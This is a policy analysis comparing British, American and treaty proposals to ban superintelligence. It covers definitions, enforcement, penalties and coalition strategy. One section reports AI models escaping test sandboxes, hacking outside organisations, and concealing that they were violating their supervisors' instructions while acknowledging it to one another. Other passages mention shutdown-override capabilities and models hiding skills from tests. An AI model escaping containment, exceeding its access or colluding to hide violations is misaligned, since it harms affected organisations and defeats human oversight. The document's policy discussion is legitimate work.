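The bill restricts self-improvement less than *A Narrow Path*, the plan ControlAI published in 2024. The plan would have stopped AI from playing "a major role" in improving AI, even with human approval. The bill applies only when AI systems do a substantial part of the research with "material autonomy". A system has this autonomy if it shapes the goals, designs or methods of the research without a person specifying or approving them before each important stage. This is close to the Beijing red line of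 2024, except that the bill does not require human assistance.

The research that Claude leads at Anthropic might therefore be illegal in Britain if nobody approved its methods beforehand. Anthropic could probably comply by adding approvals, but as with the Beijing line, a hurried employee could approve the work without understanding it.

The bill is stricter than the plan on chip design. The plan left companies free to use AI for this, but the bill lists the design of specialised AI hardware as part of AI research, so it would cover a system that did such work with material autonomy.

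ControlAI's earlier briefs for legislators proposed requiring a licence for training runs above 10²⁵ FLOP. The draft bill has no FLOP limit and replaces licences with supplier records and rules about models' skills. Better algorithms therefore can't make its limits obsolete, which is an advantage over a fixed compute threshold. But a developer may learn only after training that a model has become much better at hacking. An improvement is "material" if an expert would consider it meaningful, and experts might well disagree.

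### Penalties, inspections and the duty to seek a treaty

A court could fine a guilty company up to £18 million or 10 per cent of its worldwide turnover, whichever is higher. A company with a turnover of £20 billion could face a fine of up to £2 billion, plus up to about £2.7 million for each day it continued the offence. The court would also have to order the destruction of the relevant models, data and hardware, unless investigators needed them. Individuals who took part would also be guilty unless they did not intend the offence, could not reasonably have known about it and had taken all reasonable steps to avoid it.

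Inspectors could enter any premises except private homes and test a company's AI systems without letting the company watch. The secrecy would make it harder for a developer to train its next model to pass the test. MIRI's draft treaty also includes challenge inspections, but would give the host country 24 hours' notice.

The Home Secretary could also stop work for up to six months at a time if a system's skills were approaching a level that threatened national security, even if the company had broken no law. This power resembles the halt in Otto Barten's Conditional AI Safety Treaty. It might be the most useful clause in the bill, because a minister could use it without first proving that anyone was building a superintelligence.

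The bill's offences would take effect three months after it became law, but ministers would have six months to set up the schemes that protect whistleblowers and people who report accidents. This timing needs work, because for up to three months a researcher who accidentally produced a dangerous result might be safer keeping quiet.

The bill would require the government to seek a worldwide ban on superintelligence, with inspections and a way for more countries to join later. Ministers would have to convene an international meeting in each half of the year and report annually to Parliament on the negotiations. They would also plan what to do if somebody built a superintelligence, and rehearse those plans every six months. The draft names the Five Eyes, an intelligence alliance of Britain, the United States, Canada, Australia and New Zealand, as partners for the talks. It doesn't name China,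 though ministers could invite any country.

The British ban would take effect without waiting for a treaty and has no end date or conditions for lifting it. It would apply only if a substantial part of the work took place in Britain. Google DeepMind, which has its headquarters in London, would have to change its plans or move people abroad, while a company working entirely in California could ignore the law. The treaty would have to provide nearly all the protection against a superintelligence built elsewhere.

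### The letter and the government's refusal

Three days after Sobel introduced the bill, more than 70 MPs and peers wrote to Prime Minister Andy Burnham asking him to support it and to pursue an international agreement in 2027, when Britain would chair the G20 group of large economies. Stan (2026), in *70 UK lawmakers want a superintelligence ban, No 10 says no*, reports that the signatories came from Labour, the Conservatives, the Liberal Democrats and the SNP, among others. They included 15 former ministers and Robin Butler, a former head of the civil service. The letter explicitly backs a ban, so it is better evidence of support for the bill than the coalition of 125, though it has far fewer names.

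The government replied that the bill was not the right approach. But it was exploring narrower measures against national security risks, according to *UK govt won't back ban on superintelligent AI* (Figueiredo, 2026).

Ministers had explained their reasoning earlier. In a written answer titled *Artificial Intelligence* (Narayan, 2025), the technology minister Kanishka Narayan accepted that the possibility of superintelligence "must be taken seriously", but described the evidence as uncertain. In April 2026 he added, in another answer with the same title (Narayan, 2026), that the "vast majority" of AI systems should be regulated at the point of use. The same model poses different risks in a hospital and in a bank, and the existing regulators know those fields. Regulating at the point of use is sensible for most AI, but it doesn't help much if the danger begins inside a laboratory, before anybody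 uses the system. Narayan's words "vast majority" leave room for exceptions.

The Commons scheduled the bill's second reading, the first debate on its principles, for 13 November. MPs probably didn't debate it that day, because *Ben Lake to lead first Commons debate on regulating advanced AI* (Davies, 2026), published in the Cambrian News five days later, describes a forthcoming debate led by Lake, a Plaid Cymru MP, as the first on the subject. Private members' bills like Sobel's very rarely become law because Parliament gives them so little time, as Pinsent Masons' *Lawmakers seek ban on ‘superintelligent’ AI* points out.

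In November the Commons committee on business, innovation, science and trade also asked for an AI Safety and Security Bill in the next session, according to Society for Computers & Law's *House of Commons Select Committee calls for an AI Safety and Security Bill*. The committee wants a new regulator that could pause high-risk training, require independent checks of developers' safety claims and block the release of unsafe systems. This would be closer to a conditional halt than to Sobel's prohibition, because companies could continue until the regulator found a reason to stop them. The committee would let ministers decide how much risk is acceptable.

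By the end of the month Burnham himself was calling recursive self-improvement a "dangerous tipping point". 10 Downing Street's *We need to draw a line in the sand* sets out the guardrails he wants the G20 to agree in a "Manchester Compact" in November 2027. They cover human control, public benefit, openness about risks and independent checks on developers. The announcement doesn't mention a ban.

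Burnham relied on a letter from the AI Security Institute. According to The Straits Times' *Britain’s Burnham warns AI could outpace human control, calls for global action*, the institute found "no reliable evidence" that current safety techniques would be adequate for substantially more capable systems, though it was highly uncertain about how fast AI would advance. If it is right about the techniques, nobody can yet promise that such systems would meet Burnham's first guardrail, and his compact would need to specify what developers may build in the meantime. Sobel's bill does specify this, even if the government dislikes its terms.

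### The Ban Artificial Superintelligence Act

Sanders had started with a moratorium on new data centres, the buildings that house AI chips. He introduced it in March 2026, to last until Congress passed a law protecting the public from AI. The bill went to the Committee on Commerce, Science, and Transportation (U.S. Senate, 2026). Its findings quote warnings from Elon Musk and Dario Amodei, according to the section-by-section summary (*Artificial Intelligence Data Center Moratorium Act*, 2026). The bill would have slowed the growth of computing capacity, but companies could have continued to train more powerful models on the chips they had.

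The September bill deals with the models directly. Sanders, an independent senator from Vermont, and Casar, a Texas Democrat who chairs the Congressional Progressive Caucus, announced it on 3 September and introduced it on the 23rd. According to their release, reproduced in Orlando Advocate's *Sanders, Casar Introduce Legislation to Create New Federal Agency*, the bill would permanently ban developing or deploying superintelligence and impose an immediate but temporary pause on other advanced AI.

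The pause would last until a new cabinet-level Department of Artificial Intelligence was operating and had set rules and procedures for reviewing models. After that, advanced systems would need federal approval before deployment, according to the Los Angeles Times' *Sen. Bernie Sanders unveils bill to ban artificial superintelligence* (2026). The scope of the pause depends on which systems count as advanced, but the release doesn't define the term.

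The president would choose the head of the department, and so would have heavy influence over the length of the pause. A president who disliked the law could have weak rules written quickly, while one who favoured a long halt could take years over them. Setting up the department would also be a large task. America's current counterpart to the British institute receives about $10 million a year, roughly an eighth of the British budget, according to the Associated Press' *UK's Burnham warns the world is at an AI tipping point* (2026).

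The department would monitor AI systems from development through use and supervise the removal of dangerous capabilities, such as overriding a shutdown command. If a company built a superintelligence anyway, the department would supervise its destruction. Casar says the bill would also immediately halt AI's capacity to develop new AI "instead of humans". That covers fully automated AI research, but it is unclear from his phrase whether a lab could let AI do most of the research under supervision.

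Removing a capability is harder than banning it. Companies can retrain a model to refuse certain requests, but the model may still have the skill, and the department's tests could miss it, as could an audit under the Conditional AI Safety Treaty. The department would at least have the power to keep a system off the market if it had doubts about it.

Individuals who broke the law could go to prison for up to 20 years, which the sponsors compare with the existing penalties for unlawfully developing nuclear weapons. Companies could face a "corporate death penalty", which MeriTalk's *Sen. Sanders Introduces Bill to Ban Superintelligent AI* explains as forced dissolution and loss of the company charter. Dissolution would probably deter a large developer more than the British fines would, because a company can pay a fine and keep operating.

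Parts of the bill closely resemble earlier proposals. *The Ban Artificial Superintelligence Act*, Sanders and Casar's summary, counts a system as superintelligent if it could "plan and execute the disempowerment of humanity". MIRI's draft treaty uses nearly the same phrase, with "destruction" in place of "disempowerment". The summary also covers a system that somebody could "easily" modify to reach the forbidden level, as Anthony Aguirre's definition of autonomy does. The wording was still changing in September. The first summary included systems that match human performance in many fields, whereas the release issued when the bill was introduced requires them to exceed it in most.

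The ban's permanence is a bigger departure. The Statement on Superintelligence would lift its prohibition once scientists and the public agreed, and MIRI's researchers also expect their halt to end one day. The sponsors' release gives no conditions for ending the ban. Dean Ball objected to the Statement's conditions, so he might mind a permanent ban less, but he fears a federal department with power to approve AI systems, which the sponsors also propose. The department and the dissolution of companies also go beyond what the earlier roadmaps and treaties had worked out for the United States.

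The bill would make it American policy to pursue international agreements, coordination with allies and export controls to prevent anyone from building superintelligence. The British draft is more detailed, with a timetable of meetings and a list of what the treaty should contain.

### The summer's incidents

In a 3 September release, *Sanders, Casar to Introduce Legislation to Ban Artificial Superintelligence*, Sen. Bernie Sanders complained of a "frightening new story" about AI nearly every day. MeriTalk describes the incidents at three companies that his office cited. OpenAI models under test had broken out of an isolated environment and compromised Hugging Face, which hosts AI models. Claude models had reached the internet from the test environments of outside firms and entered the real systems of three organisations. A Meta model had hacked another company after a misconfigured test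 gave it internet access.

The OpenAI models also tried to hide what they were doing. Axios' *Bernie Sanders floats ban on superintelligent AI* (2026) reports that they acknowledged to one another that they were violating their supervisors' instructions.

These incidents give good reason to think that developers can't yet contain their own agents reliably. Sobel called the summer's events "an early warning shot". They strengthen the case for ControlAI's old rule against systems that can break out of their environment, and for a pause while regulators write containment standards. They support a permanent ban less directly, because none of these systems was a superintelligence and a correct setting would have prevented at least the Meta incident. An advocate of a ban could answer that companies that make such mistakes with today's models will probably make them with more dangerous ones, and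 that the damage may then be irreparable.

Juan Felipe Cerón Uribe, a safety researcher at OpenAI, and Swante Scholz, an engineer at Google DeepMind, endorsed the bill, though Scholz made clear that he wasn't speaking for his employer. Escapes by AI agents can be used to argue for ordinary regulation as well as prohibition. Ten House members from both parties cited such escapes when they asked their leaders to speed up existing oversight bills, according to ExecutiveGov's *Sanders, Casar Propose Ban Artificial Superintelligence Act*.

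### Opposition in the United States

President Trump, who has made beating China in AI a national priority, wrote in September that the only guardrail AI needs is a "STRONG AND SMART" president. His administration prefers voluntary arrangements. A June order, for example, lets developers share models with the government before releasing them. The bill would also have to pass a Republican-controlled Congress that has struggled to agree on much milder rules.

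The argument about China is the most serious of these obstacles, because it follows from what the ban's own supporters say. Under the Sanders and Casar bill, American developers would have to stop at once, and the search for agreements would begin afterwards. MIRI estimates that a Chinese company would catch up in around six months. Export controls might slow Chinese companies, but the bill's safety case still depends on a treaty that might take far longer than that to negotiate. Its sponsors could reply that a country that has already stopped would be more credible in negotiations.

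Congress also has a less drastic option in the *Artificial Intelligence Risk Evaluation Act of 2025*. As summarised by Legisletter, it would have the Department of Energy test systems trained with more than 10²⁶ FLOP, and fine developers at least $1 million a day if they refused. Amodei has since published his own outline for legislation. Either approach would let companies keep developing more capable AI under supervision, so it would be much easier to support for legislators who aren't convinced that superintelligence is near. Bills that haven't passed when the present Congress ends in early January 2027 will lapse, and Sanders and Casar would then have to introduce theirs again.

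One American legislature, the city council of Bloomington, Indiana, passed a ban by seven votes to none, but the mayor, Kerry Thomson, announced a veto on 19 November. Indiana Public Media's *Mayor Thomson vetoes superintelligence ordinance* (2026) quotes her objection that the city didn't know how it would identify violations or what authority it had to regulate them. She was especially troubled that enforcement might mean monitoring private digital activity. Dave Rollo, the councillor who wrote the ordinance, conceded that it was unenforceable for now and hoped that other cities would follow.

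A national government could inspect data centres and question chip suppliers, which Bloomington can't. But Thomson's worry about privacy would return if better algorithms made it possible to do the forbidden work on ordinary computers. The British draft keeps inspectors out of private homes, so Parliament would then have to choose between that protection and enforcing the ban.

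## What each proposal bans and what it leaves legal

Bloomington's mayor vetoed the city's ban partly because the city didn't know how it would identify a violation. Drafters of national laws and treaties have the same problem, because inspectors have to be able to tell a forbidden system from a legal one, preferably before anyone finishes building it.

### Legal definitions of superintelligence

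The 2025 Statement on Superintelligence defines superintelligence by performance across cognitive tasks. Most draft treaties and statutes instead use a test based on what a system could do to people who tried to stop it. For Scher and colleagues, the test is whether it could destroy humanity. In ControlAI's draft for Britain, it is whether the system could seriously damage national security by neutralising or getting round the authorities. A guest commentary from RUSI, a British defence think tank, argues that a technology nobody can control would strip every state of its sovereignty. That could worry an MP who doubts that AI will kill everyone, so ControlAI's test might appeal to a national parliament.

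The American sponsors have described the systems they want to ban in several ways. In their first summary, Sanders and Casar include systems that "match or exceed" human performance across a broad range of tasks, as well as any that could disempower humanity, "including by overthrowing or undermining the U.S. government". Gizmodo's *Bernie Sanders Calls for Global Ban on AI ‘Superintelligence’* quotes a statement about systems that "surpass human intelligence". In a release from his Senate office, Sanders promises to ban "systems that humanity cannot fully control".

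These wordings would ban very different systems. Today's chatbots arguably already match people across a broad range of tasks, though they don't surpass them at everything. Nobody fully controls a large language model, so Sanders's phrase, taken literally, would cover nearly every chatbot on the market, though he was presumably describing an aim. The statement in Gizmodo sets a higher bar for intelligence than the first summary, but it would also ban any system, regardless of its intelligence, that could overthrow governments or had dangerous abilities such as subverting shutdown commands.

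| Text | What counts as superintelligence | When somebody could check |
|---|---|---|
| Statement on Superintelligence | AI that significantly outperforms all humans on essentially all cognitive tasks | After training, by comparing it with people |
| Scher and colleagues, draft agreement | AI that could plan and successfully carry out the destruction of humanity | Never conclusively, short of a catastrophe |
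| ControlAI, British draft bill | AI that can seriously damage British security because it can neutralise, displace, circumvent or subvert the authorities | After training, and only in part, by testing skills such as hacking |
| ControlAI, on the British "kill switch" amendment | AI that can, by itself, compromise national security, escape human oversight and upend international stability | After training, and only in part |
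| Sanders and Casar, first summary | AI that matches or exceeds humans across a broad range of tasks, or could easily be modified to; or AI that could disempower humanity | After training for the first test; never conclusively for the second |

A test of performance and a test of power can classify the same system differently. A system that beats everyone at every cognitive task is a superintelligence under the Statement, even if it runs on an isolated computer and can't influence its operators. Under the British draft, lawyers could argue about whether that system "can" damage the country while it stays isolated. A swarm of hacking agents that could evade the police and do serious damage would be a superintelligence under the British draft, even if it were poor at most intellectual work. The British test also depends on how strong the state is. If the army and police improved their computer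 security, a system could stop being a superintelligence without anybody changing it.

No one can apply these definitions to a system before it is trained. *A Narrow Path* acknowledges in its introduction that people can't predict how intelligent advanced AI systems will be. Scher and colleagues would rather limit abilities, but they chose to limit computation for the same reason.

### What regulators would measure instead

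Every plan that an inspector could enforce therefore restricts something easier to observe than superintelligence. Each such restriction bans some work that would not lead to superintelligence and leaves legal some work that could.

Computation is the only criterion that developers can estimate fairly precisely beforehand. But a limit on it wrongly catches large systems that do one harmless thing. By Aguirre's figures, training the protein model AlphaFold took roughly 2 × 10²⁰ FLOP, far below every proposed limit. A successor trained with ten thousand times as much would break MIRI's limit even if it could only model proteins. A limit on training computation also misses improvements made after training, such as letting a model compute for longer before it answers. Scher and colleagues concede that such improvements could undermine their plan if governments wait.

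Counting chips has similar faults. Scher and colleagues found no clear boundary between AI chips and other advanced chips, so their draft uses total computing capacity instead. They admit that this would cover military and intelligence data centres whose work is unrelated to AI. It would also miss small clusters that are nominally separate but used together.

Autonomy is closer to what people fear, but it depends on how someone uses a system. A passive model can be dangerous if its user does whatever it recommends. The British draft handles this fairly well by treating a system as acting independently even when humans only supply resources or access, or carry out its instructions. But the rule also covers harmless agents, such as one that runs a profitable shop.

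A regulator can also restrict training methods, as MIRI proposes with its list of approved techniques. A hospital that wanted to train a model to read medical scans in a new way would need approval above 10²² FLOP, however safe the method was. A developer could still build a more capable model with approved techniques by using better data.

The British draft adds skills, such as hacking and manipulation. The Home Secretary's rules must also make developers manage abilities likely to improve a listed skill indirectly. Programming is one such ability, so the rules could cover most of what makes a general model useful. But the draft requires the burden to be proportionate to the risk, and ministers would have to explain to Parliament why the precautions went no further than necessary.

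### Whether superintelligence can be defined in law

Dean Ball objected that any definition broad enough to catch a real superintelligence would also catch useful systems. Even "artificial intelligence" has no universally accepted definition, as Mondaq (2026) points out in a legal commentary on the British bill. The draft bill uses the term for any system that can adapt its behaviour in ways its developers didn't fully specify, which could include a spam filter. Scher and colleagues admit that their definition might cover a spellchecker.

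This broad definition of AI does little harm, because a spam filter would still have to meet a second, much more demanding test to count as a superintelligence. The breadth is also useful, Scher and colleagues argue, because if a treaty banned only machine learning, researchers might pursue superintelligence by another method that the treaty didn't cover.

The second test is harder to apply, but a court may never need to. Under MIRI's draft, anyone who breaks the training limits without permission is presumed to be trying to build superintelligence. British prosecutors could rely on the separate offence of automating AI research. In both texts, the definition mainly states the purpose of the measurable rules, and those rules can be precise even if the definition is vague.

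Ball's objection is much stronger against the American summary. Apart from the temporary pause, the summary contains no measurable limit, so a company would have to guess whether its next model was banned. The new federal department could set numerical limits later, though the sponsors haven't said that it must.

Ball's worry that a ban would deprive people of useful AI still applies when the ban uses measurable limits. The mathematical and legal reasoner he imagines might be harmless, but under MIRI's draft nobody could train it with more than 10²⁴ FLOP without an exemption. Scher and colleagues openly accept that their plan would sacrifice some of AI's benefits, and they list this first among its drawbacks.

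### Exceptions for narrow AI, tools and existing models

Scher and colleagues would let their inspectorate exempt some activities. They name self-driving vehicles, medical technology and safety evaluations, and the inspectorate's director could add others he or she considered safe. An exempt project could exceed even the 10²⁴ limit under supervision. If a smaller exempt run would normally need permission, the inspectors would approve it by default. The United States or China could veto any exception, including one for a company in another country.

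Aguirre's exception depends on a system's properties, not its field. *Keep the Future Human* argues that tool AI can be extremely capable if it doesn't combine high autonomy, generality and intelligence, and if its makers can control it to a degree that matches its abilities. A medical system that combined all three wouldn't be exempt just because it was medical. ControlAI's 2024 plan similarly favors narrow AI, because developers can more easily show what a narrow system can't do.

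The British draft has no exception for narrow AI, which stays legal because it doesn't meet the draft's definitions. A company that deliberately improved a listed skill couldn't defend itself by saying the work was a by-product of other research. MIRI's draft is more permissive on this point because a safety evaluator could apply for an exception.

The proposals also differ on existing models. MIRI would allow their continued use but restrict further training. The British draft forbids operating a system only if it is a superintelligence. The American pause applies to development, so products already on sale could presumably stay on sale unless they met the definition of superintelligence. Aguirre's caps apply to both training and running models, so a company might have to scale back or withdraw a product that exceeded the caps.

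### Four systems under seven proposals

The table assumes a protein model the size of AlphaFold, a system that only drives cars, a chatbot trained with between 10²⁵ and 10²⁷ FLOP, and an agent, built on such a chatbot, that writes training code for its successor.

| Proposal | Protein-structure model | Self-driving system | General chatbot of today's size | Agent that writes AI training code |
|---|---|---|---|---|
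| *A Narrow Path*, with ControlAI's later briefs | Legal | Legal | A new one needs a licence and a safety case | Illegal if its role is major |
| Conditional AI Safety Treaty | Legal | Legal | Legal unless an audit finds unacceptable risk | Legal unless an audit finds unacceptable risk |
| *Keep the Future Human* | Legal, perhaps after a safety case | Legal under existing rules | Legal below the caps, with registration and audits | Needs approval if it is autonomous, general and expert; its computation may count towards the successor's total |
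| Statement on Superintelligence | Legal | Legal | Legal | Legal if the successor isn't a superintelligence |
| Scher and colleagues, draft agreement | Legal | Legal; training may exceed the limit with permission | Existing ones stay in use; training a new one is illegal | Legal for permitted runs with approved methods; illegal for finding better methods |
| ControlAI, British draft bill | Legal | Legal | Legal to run; training a better one is risky if listed skills improve | Illegal if it does much of the research without human approval before each important stage |
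| Sanders and Casar, American bill | Legal | Probably legal | New ones probably paused; existing ones possibly illegal under the first summary | Illegal if fully automated; unclear if people supervise |

The seven proposals agree almost completely about the protein model and the car. Even the British list of dangerous skills leaves both alone. It covers designing biological weapons without meaningful human direction, which a model that only predicts protein structures can't do. It also covers designing or making vehicles that could hurt people, but not driving them. (An AI engineer that designed a self-driving car by itself might have a listed skill, while the car's own software would not.)

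The proposals differ most on the agent. The Statement would leave it legal, whereas ControlAI's 2024 plan would ban it even if a person approved every line of code it wrote.

### Whether the line between tools and general AI would hold

Critics can object that these exceptions apply to a disappearing industry, because general models now do much of the work that narrow ones used to do. A company that wants a translator or a medical assistant may find it cheaper to adapt a general model than to train a narrow one. The product is then narrow only in how it is used, because the same model could also do other tasks.

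MIRI's exception for medicine is hard to limit to narrow systems. A network trained only on scans stays narrow however large it gets, but a system that talks to patients needs ordinary language and a good deal of general knowledge. If the inspectorate let a company train such a system with 10²⁵ FLOP, the result could be a powerful general model approved as a medical one.

The boundary between a tool and an agent is even weaker, since a short program can often turn a tool into an agent. Better supporting software also made GPT-4 Turbo far better at hacking without retraining. A regulator who approved the passive model would in effect have approved the agent too.

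Aguirre counts a system as autonomous if someone could easily make it autonomous, and the American sponsors likewise count systems that people could easily modify. Both definitions cover systems that don't yet qualify, but they also make nearly every capable general model a candidate for the strictest rules. Neither text defines "easily", which could mean an afternoon's programming or a month's.

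MIRI's draft relies much less on the distinction. If nobody may train more capable general models, added software can only bring out abilities that existing models already have. How much it could bring out is uncertain, so Scher and colleagues want inspectors to watch for new prompting methods that make an old model perform much better. But their text is unclear about whether people may develop such methods, so an engineer who writes agent software couldn't tell whether the work was legal. The article on research names training methods, but according to the commentary, the ban must also cover better algorithms for running models.

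Another approach is to make developers prove where a system's abilities end. *Bounded AI might be viable*, a post on LessWrong, calls a system unbounded if nobody can justify an upper limit on its abilities low enough to rule out a catastrophe. A bounded system works within one field, and its effects there stay within set limits. This test closely resembles ControlAI's rule against unbounded AI. A developer couldn't pass it by calling a general model a medical assistant. Nobody can yet give a convincing limit for a large general model, so in practice the test would ban most new ones.

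Advocates can fairly add that people would lose less than the objection suggests. Aguirre's Keep the Future Human website claims that developers could probably train a narrow system to beat humans at nearly any discrete, well-defined task. That seems plausible for reading scans or predicting the weather, but much less so for work that largely involves finding out what a client wants. For that work, people would have to rely on existing general models, where the law still allowed them.

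The line therefore looks firm for systems like AlphaFold but weak for general models. MIRI could strengthen its medical exception by requiring any model trained above the limit to be incompetent outside medicine. Inspectors would have to test for that incompetence, and a model might fail at non-medical tasks during testing yet still be able to do them.

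## Who must join, and in what order

A definition binds only the countries that adopt it, even if inspectors can apply it. MIRI's researchers would begin with the United States and China. A plan from late 2025 would begin with middle powers, meaning other states with economic or diplomatic weight. The British and American bills of 2026 would each begin with one country, whose government would then seek treaty partners.

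### The United States and China first

In the draft agreement by Scher and colleagues, an Executive Council governs the treaty, and at first only the United States and China sit on it. The council sets policy and the budget, and it can appoint and recall the head of the inspectorate, who serves a four-year term. New decisions need both members' agreement, and either member can veto the inspectorate's decisions. Other parties may suggest amendments and attend a review conference every three years, and the council can invite some of them to its debates, but they have no vote.

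The draft compares this council to the board of the IAEA, the nuclear inspectorate, but the resemblance is slight because that board has 35 members. The draft keeps the number of decision-makers small so that the rules can change quickly. It assumes that other strong states will join only if it serves their interests, and it leaves negotiators to decide who gets a seat. MIRI's summary of the agreement allows for a council that never grows beyond the first two members. Giving out seats to attract members would make proposals harder to pass, because every seat comes with a veto. If each member independently accepted nine proposals in ten, a council of two would adopt 81 per cent of them and a council of seven only 48 per cent.

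Taiwan makes most of the world's AI chips, but Beijing claims the island and is very unlikely to sign a treaty that includes it as an equal party. Scher and colleagues propose copying Taiwan's nuclear arrangement. Taiwan isn't a party to the Non-Proliferation Treaty, but it considers itself bound by the treaty's principles and admits IAEA inspectors under an agreement with the agency and the United States. Taiwan could likewise declare that it accepts the AI treaty and open its chip factories to inspection. This is probably the best model available, though Taiwan would have more reason to fear an AI inspectorate that answers partly to Beijing than it has to fear the IAEA, which answers to 35 governments.

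Other countries would join largely to get chips. Under the draft, only parties may own or operate AI chips that could lead to superintelligence if unsupervised. In a post on partial adoption, MIRI points out that a coalition would need only a few suppliers. American companies design most of the chips, and three Korean and American firms dominate the market for the fast memory those chips use. Chips also wear out, so an outsider's stock would shrink every year. Members would get access to the coalition's computers for approved work, and poorer members would get help with the costs. Outsiders would face import bans on their AI services.

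MIRI also describes how the coalition could stop growing. Its early members would have the most outsiders to watch and the fewest partners to share the cost. That would put off small countries, so MIRI wants the founders to pay for much of the early monitoring. Companies in countries that stayed out could undercut those in member states, whose owners would then lobby against joining. A few skilled researchers who moved abroad could greatly help an outside project. The draft would make it illegal for members' citizens to assist such projects anywhere, and MIRI would pay former AI developers to do safer research. The worst case is a country that thinks it can finish a superintelligence before anyone stops it. If other members doubted that they could stop it in time, they might leave the treaty and race too.

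None of this helps until the first two countries agree, and the draft concedes that in mid-2025 neither was worried enough to do so. Its appendix therefore sketches a gradual path, which it presents as hypothetical rather than as a recommendation.

| Stage | What governments would do | Effect on AI training |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | The United States and China jointly renounce certain uses of AI, including first use of AI cyberattacks on critical infrastructure, and begin tracking chips | None |
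| 2 | They open secure channels, confidentially disclose their most consequential systems every year and announce large training runs in advance | Notice only |
| 3 | They negotiate the treaty's limits and test ways to check how chips are used | None until they agree |
| 4 | The treaty takes effect | Runs above the limit stop |
| 5 | Countries work on alignment, misuse, unemployment and the concentration of power | The limits stay |
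| 6 | Countries build superintelligence using the solutions they have found | The limits presumably end |

This order is realistic, since rivals usually exchange information before they accept limits. But the first three stages have no deadlines and needn't slow anyone down. Delay makes a halt harder to enforce, so the two countries could complete the first two stages in good faith and still be too late for the fourth.

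### A coalition of middle powers

The plan for middle powers doesn't assume that either superpower will cooperate at the start. Anton Leicht, in *How AI Safety Is Getting Middle Powers Wrong*, attributes it to the AI safety organisations ControlAI and Conjecture. According to the plan, a country such as Canada or South Korea can't compete seriously in a race to superintelligence. It can ally itself with a superpower and hope that the winner respects its sovereignty afterwards, but that hope fails if the winner breaks its word or loses control of what it has built.

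The middle-power proposal would instead have these countries sign a binding agreement to prevent superintelligence everywhere. For verification, members could use rules like those in MIRI's draft, which include training limits, chip tracking and inspections. The agreement would add trade restrictions to press other countries into accepting these rules. Members would stop exporting AI hardware and software to nonmembers and restrict imports of AI services from them.

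Penalties would then rise with the danger. The agreement would list red lines for AI research and attach a response to each, starting with tighter export controls and moving through targeted sanctions and a broad embargo to complete economic isolation. In extreme cases, members could claim a right of self-defence. They would all act together, so an outsider would know in advance which penalty would follow from crossing each line and couldn't easily single out one member for revenge.

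The agreement would take effect once its signatories had at least 20 per cent of the world's economic output and 20 per cent of its population, so no country would have to confront a superpower alongside only a handful of allies. The population condition is much harder to meet. The European Union, Britain, Japan, South Korea, Canada and Australia have well over a fifth of the world's output but less than a tenth of its people. The coalition would therefore need India, or a long list of countries such as Indonesia, Brazil and Nigeria, which have less control over the supply of chips and may have other priorities.

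If the coalition grew, each new member would put countries outside it at a greater disadvantage. The authors hope this would eventually turn the superpowers' rivalry to the coalition's advantage. If China joined, for example, the United States would face a bloc that included its main competitor and most of its trading partners. Each superpower would therefore have a reason to join before the other.

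The plan depends heavily on timing, as its authors admit. A government that expects superintelligence to bring it permanent dominance within a few years might put up with even complete isolation until then. Washington could also threaten or reward members one at a time. One author has accepted this criticism and suggested very heavy penalties for leaving, but added that the coalition would need governments deeply convinced of the danger.

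Leicht thinks the plan is honest about what it would take to influence the superpowers from outside, and that this makes it impossible to sell. He objects that it offers no way to back out and large rewards for defecting. He grants that countries in the chip supply chain have real leverage, but thinks they would ruin their own economies by using it. He also warns that Americans would resent foreigners who tried to regulate their companies, which would hurt advocates of AI safety in Washington. He thinks middle powers should instead prepare for misuse of AI and protect their own economies.

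The research group Forethought describes what a defector might get. It thinks American companies will probably build superintelligence, and that the United States might end up with, say, 99 per cent of world output. It argues that because Washington needs middle powers' help to beat China, they should ask for guarantees in return. The first country to take such a deal would probably get the best terms, so the offer alone could break up a coalition. But a country with 99 per cent of world output would have little reason to keep its promises, which is the risk the coalition's designers wanted to avoid.

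Middle powers have already begun to organise around much milder aims. On 21 September 2026, Finland's president, Alexander Stubb, and Norway's prime minister, Jonas Gahr Støre, launched *A Call for Control of Frontier AI Models* (2026), published on the Finnish president's website. Twenty-two leaders endorsed it, including those of Germany, Canada, Australia and South Africa, but not those of the United States, China, Britain or France, according to Hindustan Times' *World leaders call for global oversight of frontier AI models* (2026). They want compulsory testing, independent evaluations and shared reports of serious incidents. They also want the UN's members to consider a new body that would write common standards, help check compliance and call governments together once AI passes certain thresholds. The call isn't binding and doesn't specify those thresholds. It also doesn't openly propose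 a slowdown, as The Straits Times' *Singapore joins EU and other nations in call for control* points out. It shows that such countries can act without the superpowers, though signing it didn't require them to give up any trade.

### One country legislates first

A national ban needs no foreign signatures, so it could be the quickest to start. But neither the British nor the American bill gives the next country much reason to follow, apart from the example of a government that has already accepted the drawbacks of a ban.

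Countries could add some pressure by restricting access to their markets. During the UN's opening week, Aguirre's statement in *World leaders at the UN call to rein in superintelligence race* (2026) urged every country to license AI companies, halt recursive self-improvement and shut out firms that can't meet basic safety requirements. A California company that ignored a British ban on development might care about losing its British customers, but it would care much more about losing the whole European market. Leicht doubts that even Europe can still use its market this way. Brussels has repeatedly delayed enforcing its AI Act, and a developer that finds the rules too burdensome can ask the American government to retaliate.

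A British ban could last for years without stopping the main projects. An American ban would stop most of the leading companies, but it would leave China, the runner-up, free to continue. By the 2025 estimate of Scher and colleagues, the delay would be around six months. Dario Amodei's more recent remark that the US lead over China rarely exceeds 6 to 12 months doesn't change that estimate much.

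The length of a lead in months also depends on how fast the follower moves. If American developers in general had made six months' progress at the 1.9-fold pace that METR measured at Anthropic, a Chinese company working at the old speed, without comparable help from AI, would need more than eleven months to match it. A company with comparable help would need six, or perhaps less, because copying a known result is easier than finding a new one. It might slow down once it had caught up and had nobody left to copy. An American government that legislated alone would thus have roughly six months to a year to get China's agreement before it lost the lead, which is very little time to negotiate a treaty with inspections.

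### What Washington and Beijing have said

President Trump has rejected the idea of a treaty. At the UN in September 2026 he opposed any international scheme to govern AI, according to Aguirre. A few days earlier he had vowed not to allow the "destruction" of the AI industry (The Jakarta Post, *Leaders push for global AI safeguards as UN week opens*, 2026). In November, at a summit of Pacific economies in Shenzhen, he opposed "any form of globalist regulation or anything to control or stifle" the technology. He called it "almost completely good" but said it has some bad elements that people have to watch (VOA, *US, China leaders agree on human control of military SI*).

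Beijing's public comments sound friendlier but commit it to little. They support dialogue and advancing AI, but not a ban. China Daily's *Chinese, US teams hold dialogues on AI related issues* (2026) described preparatory talks in September as candid and constructive. After Trump and Xi Jinping met later that month, China called the resulting dialogue an "important pathway" for advancing AI (The Express Tribune's *China says dialogue with US ‘important pathway’ for advancing AI* (2026)).

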